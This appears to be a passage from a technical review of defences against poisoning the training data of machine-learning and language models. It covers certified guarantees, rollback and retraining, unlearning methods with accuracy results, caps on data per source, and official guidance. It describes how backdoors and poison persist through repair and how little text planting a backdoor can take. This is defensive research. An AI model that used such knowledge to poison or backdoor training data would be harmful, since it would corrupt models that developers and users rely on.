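Partition voting with 1,200 models cut the damage to logistic regression from 8.25 points to 4.68 at a ratio of 0.008. On the neural networks, the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The poison lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points, but replacing that network with 1,200 voting ones lowered it by 3.60 points without any poison. For the fully connected network, the poison lowered accuracy by 2.25 points and the defence by 3.39.

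### Guarantees for a single network

Sosnin and colleagues compute ranges that contain every parameter value the permitted poison could produce, which provides a guarantee without training thousands of models. In their 2024 experiments, this usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training. But the networks were tiny by current standards. The model of household electricity use had one hidden layer of 50 units. For a network that steers a car from camera images, they fine-tuned only the fully connected layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 units. The ranges tend to widen exponentially with depth, and a language model has dozens of layers. On handwritten digits with false labels, their method never guaranteed more than a vote of 3,000 models did.

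In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) tighten the ranges with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique that becomes slow as problems grow. They also suggest combining their approach with voting. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) average the predictions of models trained on random subsets of the data, with random noise added to the samples. Their guarantee can assume several limits on the attacker at once, such as how many samples are altered, how far each one changes and whether the labels are false. However, it doesn't cover attackers who insert new samples, as someone publishing web pages does.

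*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports the first guarantees against poisoning for generated text. They apply to choosing software tools, learning from human preferences and following instructions. Developers teach these skills after pretraining, so the guarantees don't cover pretraining itself.

### Going back and retraining

Returning to a checkpoint saved before the poison entered training removes its effects completely. The developer loses only the training done since that checkpoint. In a run like the one for the larger Olmo 3 model, losing a week of training costs roughly $340,000. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer can return to the original model.

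If the poison was spread through the whole run, the developer has to retrain without the suspect data. This works perfectly if the developer has found all the poison, but any that remains can damage the retrained model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that knowing 80% of the manipulated samples was not enough for retraining to undo the harm, even when they made up only 1% of the training set. Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point about backdoors in *Potion*, where the new model relearns the trigger from the leftover samples. Removing the right samples can still be enough, since Li and colleagues effectively eliminated three kinds of attack on image models by unlearning the samples they had traced.

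Partial removal should be more useful against general damage, which grows with the amount of poison. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the convolutional network lost less than half as much accuracy at a poison ratio of 0.03 as at 0.1. A developer who removed 70% of the poison could therefore expect to recover a good part of the lost accuracy. The comparison is only approximate, because the researchers optimised the poison separately for each ratio.

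### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain samples, using less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely so that companies could delete a person's data on request. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. No method removed every kind of poison, even though each received a complete list of the poisoned samples and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

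Repair worked better against general damage than the paper's title suggests. Pawelczyk and colleagues used gradient canceling to poison 1,250 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after ten passes of repair, a tenth the length of the original training.

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Further training of the whole network on clean images | 86.69% |
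| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80% |
| Resetting the last layers and training them again | 43.26% |
| Training a copy to agree with the old model on clean images but not on poison | 84.15% |
| Reversing the poison's gradients | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.24% |

Continuing to train on clean images recovered 87% as much accuracy as full retraining. Two passes were enough to reach 83.48%. Repairing only the last layers made the network worse than leaving it alone, so the damage was probably not confined to them.

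Further training on clean data usually failed to undo the effects of poison aimed at a single prediction. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such poison moves a model in directions that gradients from clean data barely affect, and small tests with linear regression support this. General damage, by contrast, raises the loss on ordinary data, which usually gives clean training something to correct. Recovery can still be incomplete, as it was for the language models that Xing and colleagues trained on social media posts.

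Reversing the gradients destroyed the classifier because this method raises the loss on the poisoned samples without limit. In logistic regression, a sample's gradient grows as the model's prediction for it gets worse, so the updates grow too. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies the method to models that summarise text and adds safeguards. It takes at most 50 steps, each a tenth the size of those in fine-tuning, and checks the summaries every ten steps. If their quality falls below 95% of its original level, the program restores the previous checkpoint. Unlearning about 1,000 detected samples took 30 to 40 minutes on one processor and barely changed the quality of ordinary summaries.

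Selective synaptic dampening is an unlearning method that relies on parameter sensitivity. It calculates Fisher information separately for the poisoned samples and the remaining data, then shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the poisoned samples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that the method removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned samples were known. Schoepf and Foster's refinement reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. The method works only if the poisoned samples depend on different weights from the rest of the data. Damage to core capabilities would probably involve weights that the model uses constantly, and shrinking those could make the damage worse.

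Later work has mostly confirmed the pessimistic finding. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varies greatly with the type of poisoning and its setting, even when the developer has identified all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods quickly get worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the poison. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, accepts Pawelczyk and colleagues' result and recommends poisoning as a particularly informative test.

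### Source limits, training stages and official guidance

A developer can limit general damage in advance by capping the share of the data that comes from any one source. With a cap of 0.1%, an attacker who controlled one source could raise perplexity by only about 0.1%, according to the earlier calculation, though optimised poison might raise it more. Because an attacker can run many sites, the cap has to apply to owners rather than web addresses, and owners are often hard to identify. The cap would not stop backdoors, because 0.1% of the data in the largest Olmo 3 run is about 14,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

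A developer can also train on the least trusted data first and finish with data from verified sources, so that the last stage helps undo any earlier damage. Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference, and the repaired image classifier also supports this approach. The data in the last stage then needs the strictest checks, because no later training will correct the damage it does.

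Discarding a bad source takes less computation if the developer keeps a checkpoint from the end of each training stage. If the source entered during Olmo 3's 100-billion-token second stage, repeating that stage would take about 1.7% of the computation used in pretraining, and any later stages would also need repeating. A full checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimiser state, is roughly 100 gigabytes, which costs little to store compared with the cost of training.

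Government guidance concentrates on protecting the data. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published advice on AI data security. They tell developers to use reliable sources, record where data came from, check it with cryptographic hashes and require digital signatures on revisions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, also recommends provenance and integrity checks, but describes preventing poisoning in large language model pipelines as an open problem.
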